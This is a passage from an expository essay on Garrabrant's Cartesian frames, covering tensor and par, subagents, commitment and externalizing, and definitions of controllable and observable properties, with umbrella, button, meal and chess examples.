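| **refrain** | only Bob | nobody |

Bob's frame is this matrix transposed. If both press, Alice's frame can give "both" or "only Alice", and Bob's can give "both" or "only Bob". They can agree only on "both", so h(press) is the column "Bob presses" and g(press) is "Alice presses". Checking the other joint choices in the same way fixes the rest of g and h, and exactly one morphism is left:

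| | the only environment |
|---|---|
| **both press** | both |
| **only Alice presses** | only Alice |
| **only Bob presses** | only Bob |
| **neither presses** | nobody |

If we ignore who pressed, the column contains "pressed" three times and "not pressed" once, which is the frame for the team of two. If Charlie is present and the worlds also record his choice, Alice's frame has extra columns that no longer collapse, and the tensor correctly has two environments.

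The argument generalises to worlds that each record Alice's choice a, Bob's choice b and the state x of everything else. h(b) determines an x that can depend only on b, and g(a) determines an x that can depend only on a. If these agree for every a and b, x must be constant, so the tensor's environments are exactly the possible states of everything else.

*Multiplicative Operations* works through a similar case in which Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party. If the worlds record every vote, 2 of the 256 pairs of functions are morphisms, one for each way Luke can vote. If the worlds record only whether a majority voted for the party, the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames has six different columns. Some of these columns fit a scheme in which a single voter is dictator, because Jack's coarse frame is the same under that scheme as under majority rule. Coarsening the worlds before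 combining the frames gives the same result as coarsening them afterward for sums and products, but not for tensors.

Finer worlds remove the repeated entries that make a frame informative. They also don't help with the prisoner's dilemma. Even if each world records both players' moves, the sum pairs every column of one frame with every column of the other, so it still includes a Bob who copies Alice.

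### Par and the internal hom

The dual of the tensor is *par*, written ⅋:

$$C \mathbin{\text{⅋}} D = (\hom(C^*, D),\; E \times F,\; \diamond), \qquad (g,h) \diamond (e,f) = g(e) \star f = h(f) \cdot e$$

Here it is the environments that form a team. The agent faces an environment option from each frame at once, and each of its options has to give a world that fits both. For the two coarse button frames, this is possible:

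| | both columns "presses" | only Alice's | only Bob's | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **press regardless** | pressed | pressed | pressed | pressed |
| **leave it alone** | pressed | pressed | pressed | not pressed |

In the par of the basic umbrella frame with itself, one environment option pairs rain from the first copy with sun from the second. No world is both rainy and sunny, so the agent has no options. The same thing happens whenever something outside both agents settles a fact about the world, as it nearly always does in simple examples. Garrabrant includes par for completeness and expects to use it rarely.

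The *internal hom*, written ⊸, turns the morphisms between two frames into the options of a third:

$$C \multimap D = (\hom(C,D),\; A \times F,\; \diamond), \qquad (g,h) \diamond (a,f) = g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f)$$

Garrabrant describes C ⊸ D as D with a C-shaped hole. If D is a football team and C is one of its players, C ⊸ D is the rest of the team, and its environment supplies both the match and the missing player.

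The button gives a small example. Let D be the real team of Alice and Bob, which can produce either "pressed" or "not pressed" and has one environment. There are two morphisms from Alice's frame to D. One sends both of her options to "pressed". The other sends pressing to "pressed" and refraining to "not pressed". So the internal hom is:

| | Alice presses | Alice refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **first morphism** | pressed | pressed |
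| **second morphism** | pressed | not pressed |

This is Bob's frame. Taking Alice out of the team leaves Bob, with Alice in his environment.

### The identity frames

Four of the operations have an identity, a frame that changes nothing when one combines it with another:

| frame | agent options | environment options | identity for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | none | one | sum |
| **⊤** | one | none | product |
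| **1** | one | one for each world | tensor |
| **⊥** | one for each world | one | par |

The agent of the frame 0 has no options, so the choice to act as that agent adds none. The agent of 1 has a single option and the environment determines the world, so a team gains nothing by including it. The agent of ⊥ chooses the world. Since ⊥ is the dual of 1, the environments of C ⊗ 1 are the morphisms from C to ⊥, one for each environment of C.

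The frame ⊤ has an agent but no environment, and so no worlds. It arises when one tries to team an agent with itself. In the tensor of the basic umbrella frame with itself, one joint option is for the first copy to carry an umbrella and the second not to. No world fits both choices, so no environment is left and the tensor is equivalent to ⊤. Every frame has a morphism to ⊤, which on the usual reading makes ⊤'s agent at least as strong as any other. This is hardly strength in the ordinary sense, since the agent faces no environment in which anything could go wrong.

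### The link with linear logic

The symbols come from linear logic. Because its proofs use up their premises, this logic has two kinds of "and" and two kinds of "or":

| linear logic | frames | reading |
|---|---|---|
| **⊕**, additive "or" | sum | the agent settles which frame applies |
| **&**, additive "and" | product | the environment settles which frame applies |
| **⊗**, multiplicative "and" | tensor | one agent acts for both |
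| **⅋**, multiplicative "or" | par | one agent faces both environments |
| **⊸**, implication | internal hom | D with a gap for C |
| negation | dual | agent and environment swap places |

"And" leaves the choice to the environment, which may seem backwards. A vending machine that offers tea & coffee for one coin works the same way. The customer gets only one drink but may ask for either, so the machine must be ready to supply both. The agent of a product is like the machine, and the environment is like the customer.

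In *The notion of Chu space*, Pratt calls linear logic the natural logic of Chu spaces. The game-like reading is also older than Cartesian frames. Pratt notes elsewhere that Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher were calling Chu spaces "games" in 1991.

Theorems of linear logic therefore carry over to Cartesian frames. Implications can be chained in linear logic, so for any frames C, D and G there is a morphism from (C ⊸ D) ⊗ (D ⊸ G) to C ⊸ G. Likewise, ⊗ distributes over ⊕, so a team of Bob and a Rebecca who can play chess or eat lunch is the same as a choice between two teams, Bob with the chess player and Bob with the diner.

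The match is exact for part of the logic. Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues (*Full Completeness of the Multiplicative Linear Logic of Chu Spaces*, 1999) studied Chu spaces with two possible entries, like the coarse button frames. They showed that detour-free proofs in the multiplicative part of the logic correspond one to one with the transformations between these spaces that meet a certain uniformity condition. The result doesn't cover sums and products. Linear logic also has "exponentials", which allow a proof to reuse a premise. *Dialectica and Chu Constructions* identifies these as the main difficulty in modelling the logic, and they have no counterpart among Garrabrant's operations.

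None of this is evidence that the readings in terms of agents are right. Devarajan and colleagues read the rows and columns as events and states of processes running side by side, and the same theorems hold. Linear logic also can't prove some simple facts about agents. For example, a team should be at least as strong as each of its members, and this is true of frames when the other member has at least one option. If b is one of Bob's options, then sending each of Alice's options a to the pair (a, b), and each team environment (g, h) back to h(b), gives a morphism from C to C ⊗ D. But linear logic can't prove that C implies C ⊗ D, because its theorems must hold for every frame, including 0, whose agent has no options, and a team with such a member can't do anything.

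## Subagents, and moving choices across the boundary

Garrabrant uses "subagent" for two relationships. A football player is a subagent of the team, and someone who has promised not to do something is a subagent of their earlier self, who had more options. He claims these are two cases of one concept, partly because one short definition covers both.

An example from Rohin Shah contains both relationships within one person. Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then which recipe to follow or which restaurant to visit. Suppose she has two recipes, curry and tacos, and two restaurants, a pizzeria and a grill, and suppose the environment determines the weather:

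| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **curry** | cr | cs |
| **tacos** | tr | ts |
| **pizzeria** | pr | ps |
| **grill** | gr | gs |

The world cr is the one with curry and rain, and the other names work the same way. If Alice commits to eating out, only the last two rows remain, and the Alice who chooses between them is like the person who has made a promise.

One can also split Alice into a planner, who decides whether to cook or eat out, and a picker, who has a recipe and a restaurant ready for either decision. The picker is like the football player, with the planner as a teammate. In the picker's frame, the planner's decision is part of the environment:

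| | cook, rain | cook, sun | eat out, rain | eat out, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **curry if in, pizzeria if out** | cr | cs | pr | ps |
| **curry if in, grill if out** | cr | cs | gr | gs |
| **tacos if in, pizzeria if out** | tr | ts | pr | ps |
| **tacos if in, grill if out** | tr | ts | gr | gs |

### The categorical definition

The first definition uses ⊥, the frame whose agent chooses the world and whose environment has only one option. As before, let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). Then C is a *subagent* of D, written C ◁ D, if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning that it equals a morphism from C to D followed by a morphism from D to ⊥.

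To see what this has to do with subagents, consider a morphism (g, h) from C to ⊥. Since ⊥ has only one environment option, h does nothing except pick out one environment option e of C. The adjointness condition then forces g(a) to be a · e for every a. So there is exactly one morphism from C to ⊥ for each environment option of C, and likewise for D. If we follow a morphism (g, h) from C to D by the morphism that stands for f, we get the one that stands for h(f). The definition therefore amounts to this:

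$$C \triangleleft D \iff \text{for every } e \in E \text{ there are a morphism } (g,h): C \to D \text{ and an } f \in F \text{ with } h(f) = e.$$

In other words, every situation that C's agent could face is one it could face by acting through D's agent.

The picker passes this test. For the two "cook" columns, let g take each of the picker's options to the recipe it contains, and let h take each kind of weather to "cook" with that weather. For the two "eat out" columns, use the restaurants instead. We need both morphisms because Alice's frame has only two environment options, so a single h can't reach all four of the picker's columns. In an appendix, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the condition as equivalent to having one morphism whose h reaches every column. The picker is a counterexample, so that version is too strict. It includes the Alice who has committed to eating out but excludes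 team members.

A subagent is not the same as a weaker agent. A driver who may meet a traffic jam is weaker than one who knows the road is clear, but isn't a subagent of that driver, because the first driver's trip can take 60 minutes and the second driver's can't. The frame ⊤ has no environment options, so it passes the test trivially and is a subagent of every frame, even though every frame has a morphism to it.

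### The currying definition

The second definition describes the team directly. Let Z = (X, Y, ⋄) be a frame whose "worlds" are the options of D's agent. X contains the options of one player, Y contains those of the rest of the team, and x ⋄ y is what the team does as a result. We can then put the team into its own environment:

$$D^\circ(Z) = (X,\; Y \times F,\; \bullet), \qquad x \bullet (y, f) = (x \diamond y) \star f$$

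This is the player's view of the whole situation, in which both the teammates and the team's environment count as environment. By the currying definition, C ◁ D if C is biextensionally equivalent to D°(Z) for some Z. ("Currying" is the standard name for regrouping the arguments of a function in this way.) For the picker, D is Alice's frame, and Z is:

| | cook | eat out |
|---|---|---|
| **curry if in, pizzeria if out** | curry | pizzeria |
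| **curry if in, grill if out** | curry | grill |
| **tacos if in, pizzeria if out** | tacos | pizzeria |
| **tacos if in, grill if out** | tacos | grill |

The two definitions agree. Suppose first that C passes the categorical test. Let the player's options be A, let the rest of the team's options be all the morphisms from C to D, and let a ⋄ (g, h) = g(a). In the resulting frame D°(Z), the entry in row a and column ((g, h), f) is

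$$g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f),$$

so this column is a copy of C's column h(f). By assumption, every column of C turns up in this way. D°(Z) is therefore C with some columns repeated, and the two frames are equivalent.

Conversely, suppose C is equivalent to D°(Z). For each choice y by the rest of the team, the maps x ↦ x ⋄ y and f ↦ (y, f) form a morphism from D°(Z) to D, because (x ⋄ y) ⋆ f is x • (y, f) by definition. As y varies, these morphisms reach every column of D°(Z), so D°(Z) passes the categorical test. Adding or deleting duplicates doesn't affect the result, so C passes too.

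### Additive and multiplicative subagents

C is an *additive subagent* of D if the two frames have the same environment and C's agent has a subset of the options of D's agent. Formally, there are sets X ⊆ Y and Z and a function from Y × Z to W such that, up to biextensional equivalence,

$$C \simeq (X, Z), \qquad D \simeq (Y, Z).$$

C is a *multiplicative subagent* of D if there are sets X, Y and Z and a function from X × Y × Z to W such that

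$$C \simeq (X,\; Y \times Z), \qquad D \simeq (X \times Y,\; Z).$$

Here X is the player, Y is the rest of the team and Z is everything else (Z is now a set, not a frame). The frames for D and C differ only in whether Y belongs to the environment or the agent. The names "additive" and "multiplicative" come from the previous section's sub-sums and sub-tensors, which recombine the corresponding kind of subagent with what it is missing.

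In the currying definition, additive and multiplicative subagents are opposite special cases. A subagent is additive if the rest of the team has only one option, so the player alone determines what the team does. It is multiplicative if the player and the rest can together produce everything the team can do.

If C is a multiplicative subagent of D, then D's environment is a multiplicative subagent of C's environment. For example, the picker's environment is a team of the planner and the weather, and Alice's environment, the weather, is a member of that team. This isn't true of additive subagents. The Alice who eats out faces the same weather as the original Alice, but that weather can no longer bring about a world with curry.

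The *decomposition theorem* says that every subagent can be obtained by combining these two kinds. C is a subagent of D exactly when there is a frame M such that C is a multiplicative subagent of M and M is an additive subagent of D. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues start from the currying definition, by which a subagent C is equivalent to D°(Z) for some Z. Let M be D with only those options that appear somewhere in the matrix of Z. M is D after a commitment, so it is an additive subagent of D. M keeps every option that Z uses, so D°(Z) is the same as M°(Z). Z also produces every option in M, so C is a multiplicative subagent of M. The converse holds because both kinds are subagents and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

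Garrabrant gives the example of a group of children who could play either baseball or football against another group. If they choose football, the football team is an additive subagent of the undecided group, and each player is a multiplicative subagent of the football team. He grants that the intermediate frame, here the football team, may look less natural in other cases.

Garrabrant similarly proves that there is a morphism from C to D exactly when one can get from C to D, up to equivalence, by first restricting the environment and then adding options for the agent. The driver example showed both ways of becoming stronger, with the radio report restricting the environment and the tunnel adding an option.

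It's less clear that commitment and team membership are one concept. A reader of Garrabrant's posts pointed out that category theory already has a general notion of a part, the subobject. For frames, a subobject requires a single morphism that maps different agent options to different agent options and reaches every environment option. A committed agent meets this condition, but the picker doesn't, so the standard notion separates the two relationships that Garrabrant wants to unite. The decomposition theorem shows that his broader notion is well behaved, but one could equally take the theorem as a reason to treat the two kinds of subagent as basic and the general notion as derived.

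The broader notion also allows two different frames to be subagents of each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are ordering one dessert, and Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave it to Bob:

| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake | cake |
| **pie** | pie | pie |
| **leave it to Bob** | cake | pie |

Alice is a member of the team, whose frame has a single column with the options cake and pie. If she commits to not leaving the choice to Bob, her two columns become identical, and her frame collapses to the team's. So the team is also a subagent of Alice. Leaving the choice to Bob resembles a mixed strategy in game theory, in which a player chooses between options at random. Garrabrant conjectures that, among finite frames, mutual subagents always differ by something like adding or removing such strategies.

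### Four operations

Four operations produce these relationships from a given frame. *Committing* keeps a subset B of the agent's options, and *assuming* keeps a subset F of the environment's:

$$\mathrm{Commit}^B(C) = (B, E, \cdot), \qquad \mathrm{Assume}^F(C) = (A, F, \cdot)$$

If Alice commits to eating out, she keeps only the rows for the pizzeria and the grill. If she assumes it will be sunny, she keeps all four rows but only the "sun" column. Each operation is the other applied to the dual frame, so an assumption is in effect a commitment by the environment.

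*Externalizing* moves a choice from the agent to the environment. It starts from a partition B of the agent's options, here into cooking and eating out. Let A/B be the set of functions q that select one option from each part. Then

$$\mathrm{External}^B(C) = (A/B,\; B \times E,\; \star), \qquad q \star (b, e) = q(b) \cdot e.$$

For Alice, there are 2 × 2 = 4 functions q, one for each pair of a recipe and a restaurant, and these are the rows of the picker's frame. Externalizing the other half of the decision gives the planner's frame, (B, A/B × E), which has two rows and eight columns. The planner and the picker have 2 × 4 = 8 joint options. Each of Alice's four rows appears twice among these, so the team's frame collapses to Alice's. The rows repeat because the picker's choice of restaurant makes no difference if the planner decides to cook, and the choice of recipe makes no difference if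 the planner decides to eat out.

*Internalizing* moves a choice from the environment to the agent, using a partition F of the environment's options:

$$\mathrm{Internal}^F(C) = (F \times A,\; E/F,\; \star), \qquad (f, a) \star q = a \cdot q(f)$$

If we internalize the weather in Alice's frame, the new agent has eight options, each combining a meal with a kind of weather, and only one environment option remains. Alice is a multiplicative subagent of this agent, just as the picker is a multiplicative subagent of Alice.

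Garrabrant also defines each operation by a property of the world instead of a set of options. To commit to a property, the agent keeps only the options that guarantee it. Alice can commit to not going out in the rain by keeping only curry and tacos. If she tried to commit to going out in the rain, she would have no options left, because going to the pizzeria or the grill doesn't guarantee rain. Externalizing a variable groups the options that agree on its value in every environment. Internalizing does the same for the environment's options.

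### Moving a choice out and back

Externalizing a variable and then internalizing it does not always return the original frame. In Rohin Shah's example, the variable is whether it rains. In each column, the weather is the same whichever option Alice chooses, so her options form a single group and externalizing the weather changes nothing. Internalizing it then gives her control of the weather, so she has eight options instead of four.

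The decision whether to cook might seem safer, because it was Alice's to begin with. Shah says that internalizing it in the picker's frame gives back Alice as a unified whole. This is true if the environment contains nothing else. If it also contains the weather, the result, after deleting duplicate rows, is:

| | rain | sun | rain only if she cooks | rain only if she eats out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
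| **curry** | cr | cs | cr | cs |
| **tacos** | tr | ts | tr | ts |
| **pizzeria** | pr | ps | ps | pr |
| **grill** | gr | gs | gs | gr |

The last two columns, which weren't in Alice's frame, arise because E/F contains every function that selects one environment option from each part, so the weather that goes with cooking can differ from the weather that goes with eating out. No definition of internalizing could avoid this problem in general, because the picker's frame would be the same if the weather did respond to Alice's plans. The picker only faces one plan with one kind of weather at a time. As with the button that Alice and Bob could press, the smaller frame loses a fact about the larger one.

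Externalizing is still useful when one doesn't intend to reverse it. Garrabrant uses it to represent time, by moving the choices an agent has already made into its environment.

### Philosophical uses

Garrabrant and colleagues propose three main uses for this machinery. The one they develop furthest is comparing an agent before and after a commitment. For example, a driver can take a seaside road, worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, or a highway, which is always worth 5. She then discovers a country road that is always worth 6. The driver with two roads is an additive subagent of the driver with three, and one can think of her as having committed not to take the country road.

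This captures what an agent loses by committing better than what it gains. People often commit in order to influence others. If two drivers are heading straight for each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has a reason to swerve. But in the frame, committing only deletes rows. The other driver's options all remain, and the committed driver can't guarantee anything they couldn't guarantee before. Representing the gain requires assuming that the other driver will swerve, and nothing in the frame justifies that assumption. The operation also doesn't involve time or deliberation, although the word "commitment" suggests both.

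The second use concerns a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. People make decisions in a "small world", a simplified description that leaves out most of what could matter, and the best act in that world may not be the best in a larger, more detailed one. The philosopher James Joyce approaches this by studying how to refine a decision problem, and Garrabrant and colleagues provide tools for doing so. Making a world coarser is straightforward, but refining it is harder because many detailed worlds fit one coarse description. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore let the environment fill in the details, using D°(Z), the same construction that defines subagents. For instance, Alice's planner can think in a small world that contains only "cook" and "eat out", while the environment supplies the meal and the weather.

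Their worked example only makes worlds coarser. It resembles the earlier one with fruit and chocolate, except that the coarse worlds record how much the agent enjoys the snack. This simplification is safe because it merges only outcomes of equal value. Savage's problem arises when a small world merges outcomes of different value. Suppose that cooking is always worth 4 to Alice, and eating out is worth 6 in sun and 1 in rain. Eating out is better on average only if the chance of rain is below 40%. The frame contains all the relevant worlds but not the chance of rain, so the paper gives a way to describe Savage's problem but doesn't solve it.

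The third use, comparing group and individual rationality, remains a suggestion. The *independence thesis* holds that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. Garrabrant and colleagues cite work by Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks, who showed that learning strategies which succeed for individuals in isolation can fail in groups. In that work, a group counts as rational if all its members succeed, and the group has no options of its own. Garrabrant and colleagues don't work through a case with a team of frames. They also ask how well a team can do if some members don't share its values, and they suggest, but don't carry out, applying subagents to models of how language evolved.

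These projects lack a theory of which option to choose. A frame has no probabilities, and it has utilities only if its worlds are numbers, as in the driver example. With utilities alone, one can rank the country road above the highway, which is worse in all weather, but can't rank it against the seaside road, which is better only in sun. So the theory can't yet state that an agent maximises expected utility, let alone test whether rational members form a rational team.

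Garrabrant and colleagues expect utilities to be easier to add than probabilities. Externalizing shows why probabilities could be difficult. Once the decision whether to cook is part of the picker's environment, a probability distribution over that environment must include the probability that Alice cooks. She would then need probabilities for her own choices, which caused trouble for the agent choosing between $5 and $10.

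## What an agent can control and observe, and how frames represent time

Even without probabilities, a frame determines what an agent can bring about and what it can take into account, though not which option is best. Garrabrant replaces the outputs and inputs of the usual model of agency with these two notions, then tries to derive time from them.

### What an agent can guarantee

A property of the world is a subset S of W. In the umbrella example, "it rains" is the set {ur, nr}. The agent of a frame (A, E, ·) can *ensure* S if one of its options leads to S in every environment, and it can *prevent* S if one of its options avoids S in every environment:

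$$\exists a\ \forall e:\ a \cdot e \in S \qquad\qquad \exists a\ \forall e:\ a \cdot e \notin S$$

The agent can ensure S if some row of the matrix lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside it. S is *controllable* if the agent can do both.

The person who decides about the umbrella without knowing the weather can ensure {ur, us} by carrying it and {nr, ns} by leaving it. Each option also ensures every property that follows from its set. Carrying the umbrella, for example, ensures "there is an umbrella or it rains". This person can ensure seven properties but controls only two, "there is an umbrella" and its negation. The person can't prevent "there is an umbrella or it rains", because that would require guaranteeing sun.

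This removes the need to decide what counts as an agent's real output. If a speaker can both ensure and prevent a certain mouth movement, and can do the same for certain words, then the speaker controls both the movement and the words.

The person who can look out of the window controls two more properties. "Carry it only in rain" ensures that the umbrella matches the weather, and "carry it only in sun" ensures that it doesn't.

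The third frame in Garrabrant's slides adds an environment in which a meteor strikes before the person is born:

| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **always carry it** | ur | us | m |
| **never carry it** | nr | ns | m |
| **carry it only in rain** | ur | ns | m |
| **carry it only in sun** | nr | us | m |

Now the person controls nothing. Every row contains m, so the person can't prevent a property that includes m or ensure one that excludes it. For example, the person can no longer control having an umbrella, because the meteor rules it out whatever they would have done.

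Garrabrant addresses this with the operation of assuming. If we assume there is no meteor, we delete the last column, and all four properties are controllable again. Deleting columns only makes it easier for a row to lie entirely inside or entirely outside S, so an assumption never reduces what the agent can control.

That is also the answer's weakness, because other assumptions can give an agent control in the same way. The person who can't see the weather controls whether the umbrella matches it if we assume it will be sunny, and Alice controls whether the button is pressed if we assume nobody else will press it. The frame doesn't distinguish these assumptions from "no meteor", which seems harmless only because meteors are rare. A frame has no probabilities, so a single environment that defeats the agent's choice removes control, however unlikely that environment is. Any real agent might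 die before acting, so in practice "control" always means control under assumptions that the modeller has to defend separately.

Alternatively, one can treat everything the agent can ensure as its output. Even with the meteor, the person can ensure "if there is no meteor, there is an umbrella". This approach needs no assumption, but it also counts whatever would have happened anyway as the agent's output, since any option ensures a property that holds in every world.

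### Control and strength

Garrabrant interprets a morphism from C to D as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. This can be made precise with the frame 1_S, which Garrabrant (2020) defines in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* as having a single agent option and one environment option for each world in S. Its agent has no influence over which world occurs, but is promised that it will be in S. A morphism from 1_S to C picks out an agent option a of C and sends each environment option e of C to the world a · e, which must be in S. So such a morphism exists exactly when C's agent can ensure S. If there is also a morphism from C to D, composing the two gives a morphism from 1_S to D, so D's agent can ensure S too.

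The same argument applies to combined frames. The agent of a product can ensure only what both original agents can ensure, because the environment determines which frame applies. The agent of a sum can ensure whatever either original agent can, except in a degenerate case.

Garrabrant originally claimed that the agent of a sum also controls exactly what at least one of the original agents controls. A reader, Ramana Kumar, found a counterexample, which we can describe with the button. Alice can make sure that somebody presses it, but she can't stop the other person from pressing it. A second agent, who can disconnect the button or leave it to somebody else, can make sure that nobody presses it but can't make sure that somebody does. Neither agent controls whether somebody presses the button, but an agent who can choose to act as either of them does control this. Garrabrant withdrew the claim,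 explaining that early versions of the theory had only ensurable properties, for which the corresponding result is true.

### Observing as being able to condition

The usual model treats an observation as a signal that reaches the agent. Garrabrant instead asks whether the agent can make its choice depend on S. S is *observable* if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option a that acts as a₀ if S holds and as a₁ otherwise. Formally, for every e:

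$$a \cdot e = \begin{cases} a_0 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \in S \\ a_1 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \notin S \end{cases}$$

The person with a window can observe rain. For instance, "carry it only in rain" acts as "always carry it" in rain and as "never carry it" in sun, and the other pairs of options can be combined in the same way. The person without a window has no such option and can observe only the trivial properties, those that hold in every world or in none.

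Other cases sound stranger:

| frame | controls | observes |
|---|---|---|
| **no window** | whether there is an umbrella | nothing |
| **window** | whether there is an umbrella, and whether it matches the weather | the weather |
| **window, possible meteor** | nothing | the weather, and whether a meteor strikes |
| **one row, four worlds** | nothing | everything |
| **one column, four worlds** | everything | nothing |

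The table leaves out trivial properties. In the third frame, the person "observes" a meteor that strikes before they are born, because all options lead to the same world in that case and any of them copies any other. In the fourth frame, a bystander with one option observes everything for the same reason. The agent in the last frame observes nothing, even though it can choose any world. Garrabrant explains that the definition describes what choices can depend on. A bystander has no choices to adjust, and an agent that decides whether it rains can't respond to the rain.

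Observable properties are closed under "not", "or" and "and". If the agent can observe S, it can observe "not S", since we can swap a₀ and a₁. For "S or T", suppose both S and T are observable and let a₀ and a₁ be any two options. Since S is observable, there is an option a₂ that acts as a₀ if S holds and as a₁ otherwise. Since T is observable, there is an option a₃ that acts as a₀ if T holds and as a₂ otherwise. If a₃ leads to a world outside T, it has acted as a₂, and so as a₀ if the world is in S and as a₁ if it isn't. So a₃ acts as a₀ if "S or T" holds and as a₁ otherwise. The agent can also observe "S and T", because it is the negation of "not S or not T".

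### Nothing is both controllable and observable

Suppose an agent can both control and observe S, and let e be any environment option. Since the agent controls S, it has an option a₀ that leads outside S in e and an option a₁ that leads into S in e. Since it observes S, it also has an option a that acts as a₀ if S holds and as a₁ otherwise. If a leads into S in e, then it acts as a₀, which leads outside S. If a leads outside S in e, then it acts as a₁, which leads into S. Both cases are contradictory, so an agent can both control and observe S only if the frame has no environment options.

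Because this proof uses only one column, it also shows something stronger: if S is observable, no column can contain both a world in S and a world outside it. The environment therefore determines whether S holds. This means an agent can both observe and ensure S only if S holds in every cell. An option that ensures S puts a world from S in each column, so the rest of each column must also be in S.

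An agent can observe S only if the environment settles S and the agent has the options that make use of that information. The person without a window lacks those options, so they can't observe the weather even though it is settled in each column.

### Eight definitions

Garrabrant gives eight definitions of observability and proves them equivalent. Two describe conditional policies, one for single properties and one for partitions. A partition is observable if, for every way of assigning an option to each part, the agent has an option that follows the assignment. The other six come in three pairs. In each pair, one definition specifies the pieces into which the frame splits, and the other requires only that suitable pieces exist.

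The first pair uses assumptions and the product. Assume S, then separately assume "not S", and take the product of the two resulting frames. S is observable exactly when this gives back the original frame, up to biextensional equivalence:

$$C \simeq \mathrm{Assume}^{S}(C) \mathbin{\&} \mathrm{Assume}^{\text{not } S}(C)$$

For the person with a window, the two frames are the one-column frames for rain and sun, and their product has the original four policies. The person without a window has the same one-column frames, so the product again has four rows, but the original frame had only two, and the test fails. The test also fails if the environment doesn't settle S, because some column then contains both worlds in S and worlds outside S. Both assumptions delete that column, and the product can't restore it.

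This version gives another proof that an agent can't control what it observes. If some option ensures S, the second half of the product can't have any columns, because in any such column that option would lead both to S and outside it. If some option prevents S, the first half can't have any columns either. An agent that controls S has both kinds of option, so neither half has columns and the frame must be ⊤, which has no environment options.

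The second pair uses a team. An agent is *powerless outside S* if its choice makes no difference in any environment where it could end up outside S. S is observable exactly when the frame is a tensor of two frames, one whose agent is powerless outside S and one whose agent is powerless outside "not S". For the person with a window, the first member of the team decides only what happens in rain:

| | rain | sun, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
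|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella if rain** | ur | us | ns |
| **none if rain** | nr | us | ns |

The second decides only what happens in sun:

| | sun | rain, umbrella | rain, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella if sun** | us | ur | nr |
| **none if sun** | ns | ur | nr |

Together they have four joint options. Only two environments, rain and sun, fit both tables, so the team amounts to the person with a window. Such a team can always observe S, because for any two joint options it can act as the first if S holds and as the second if it doesn't. It does this by combining the first member's part of the first option with the second member's part of the second. This works because the second member has no influence if S holds, and the first has none if it doesn't.

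The third pair internalizes S, so that the agent decides whether it holds, and then externalizes it again. This returns the original frame only if the agent could already observe S. If S is the weather, internalizing it gives the agent a choice of all four worlds. Externalizing it then leaves an agent that makes one umbrella decision for rain and another for sun, as the person with a window does. Starting with the person without a window gives the same intermediate frame, and therefore the same final one.

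Readers who checked the proofs found several gaps. Garrabrant fixed some, and a reader fixed others with Rohin Shah's help. Some definitions needed an exception for agents with no options.

The agreement between these four definitions is evidence that the concept isn't an accident of one formulation, since they start from quite different ideas: policies, what happens under assumptions, teams, and where the boundary lies. Garrabrant told Filan that he used a similar argument for subagents. An intuitive definition suggests that a concept matters, and a very short definition that agrees with it suggests that the concept is natural.

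But the definitions are less independent than they look. The product, the team and externalizing all let the agent combine any choice for one case with any choice for the other, and these combinations are the conditional policies of the original definition. The agreement between the definitions is therefore stronger evidence that the concept is coherent than that it captures what people mean by "observe".

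The definitions also suggest different views of observation, and the difference matters when observation is only approximate. In the product, each half of the agent is guaranteed that the world will be in its part. Garrabrant calls this view *updateful*, because the agent treats the worlds it has ruled out as if they didn't exist. In the team, each member is guaranteed only that its choice won't matter if the world is outside its part. He calls this view *updateless*, and he prefers it. The team still makes sense if a member's choice has a small effect outside its part, whereas the product has no similar approximate version, because a world can't be partly deleted.

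### A strict test

Rohin Shah notes that, under this definition, S is not observable if even one conditional policy is missing. Suppose we delete the row for carrying an umbrella only in sun, because the person with a window would never do that. They can still carry it only in rain, which uses information about the weather. Yet by the definition they can't observe the weather, because no remaining option matches "never carry it" in rain and "always carry it" in sun.

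Noise has the same effect. If the person relies on a forecast that is occasionally wrong, and the worlds don't record the forecast, then some column combines rain with a forecast of sun. No policy based on the forecast can respond to rain in every column, so the person observes exactly as much as somebody who ignores the forecast or flips a coin instead.

Garrabrant mentions weaker notions of observability that he doesn't develop. Suppose some worlds belong to neither S nor T. An agent could *distinguish* S from T if, for any two options, it has a third that leads to the same world as one of them in each environment, matching the first if that world is in S and the second if it is in T. This would suit someone who can tell a downpour from bright sun but may misjudge drizzle. One could also require only some of the conditional policies, such as the continuous ones. Neither idea helps with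 the forecast, which can be wrong even in a downpour. Handling the forecast would require probabilities, or some other measure of how far the agent falls short.

What an agent observes also depends on how finely we describe the world. If the worlds record only the weather, the rows of the person without a window become identical, and by the definition this person observes the weather. If the worlds record every detail of the brain of the person who has a window, no two options lead to the same world in any environment, so this person observes nothing. Observation in this sense requires worlds that leave out how the agent decided but include what the decision affected.

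Adding an option can also make something unobservable. Suppose the person with a window could also leave before dawn, when it's too dark to see the sky, and that each possible world specifies whether they do. They can't choose to leave before dawn only if it rains, so the weather is no longer observable, even though they can still see it if they stay until it is light. The definition fails here because the frame combines two decisions, one made before the observation and one made after it.

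### Time in a game of chess

Controllable and observable properties are disjoint, which suggests a direction of time, since whatever an agent observes should come before whatever it controls. To represent an agent that acts repeatedly, Garrabrant treats whole policies as options and whole histories as worlds. He then moves the agent's past choices into its environment.

Suppose Alice plays chess as white against Bob. To keep the frame small, each player has only two choices per turn, and the game stops after three moves. Alice opens with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, Bob replies with his king's pawn or his queen's pawn, and Alice then moves a knight or a bishop. There are eight possible histories. Alice has eight policies, because she picks an opening and a second move for each possible reply. Bob has four: always play the king's pawn, always play the queen's pawn, copy Alice's opening,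 or do the opposite.

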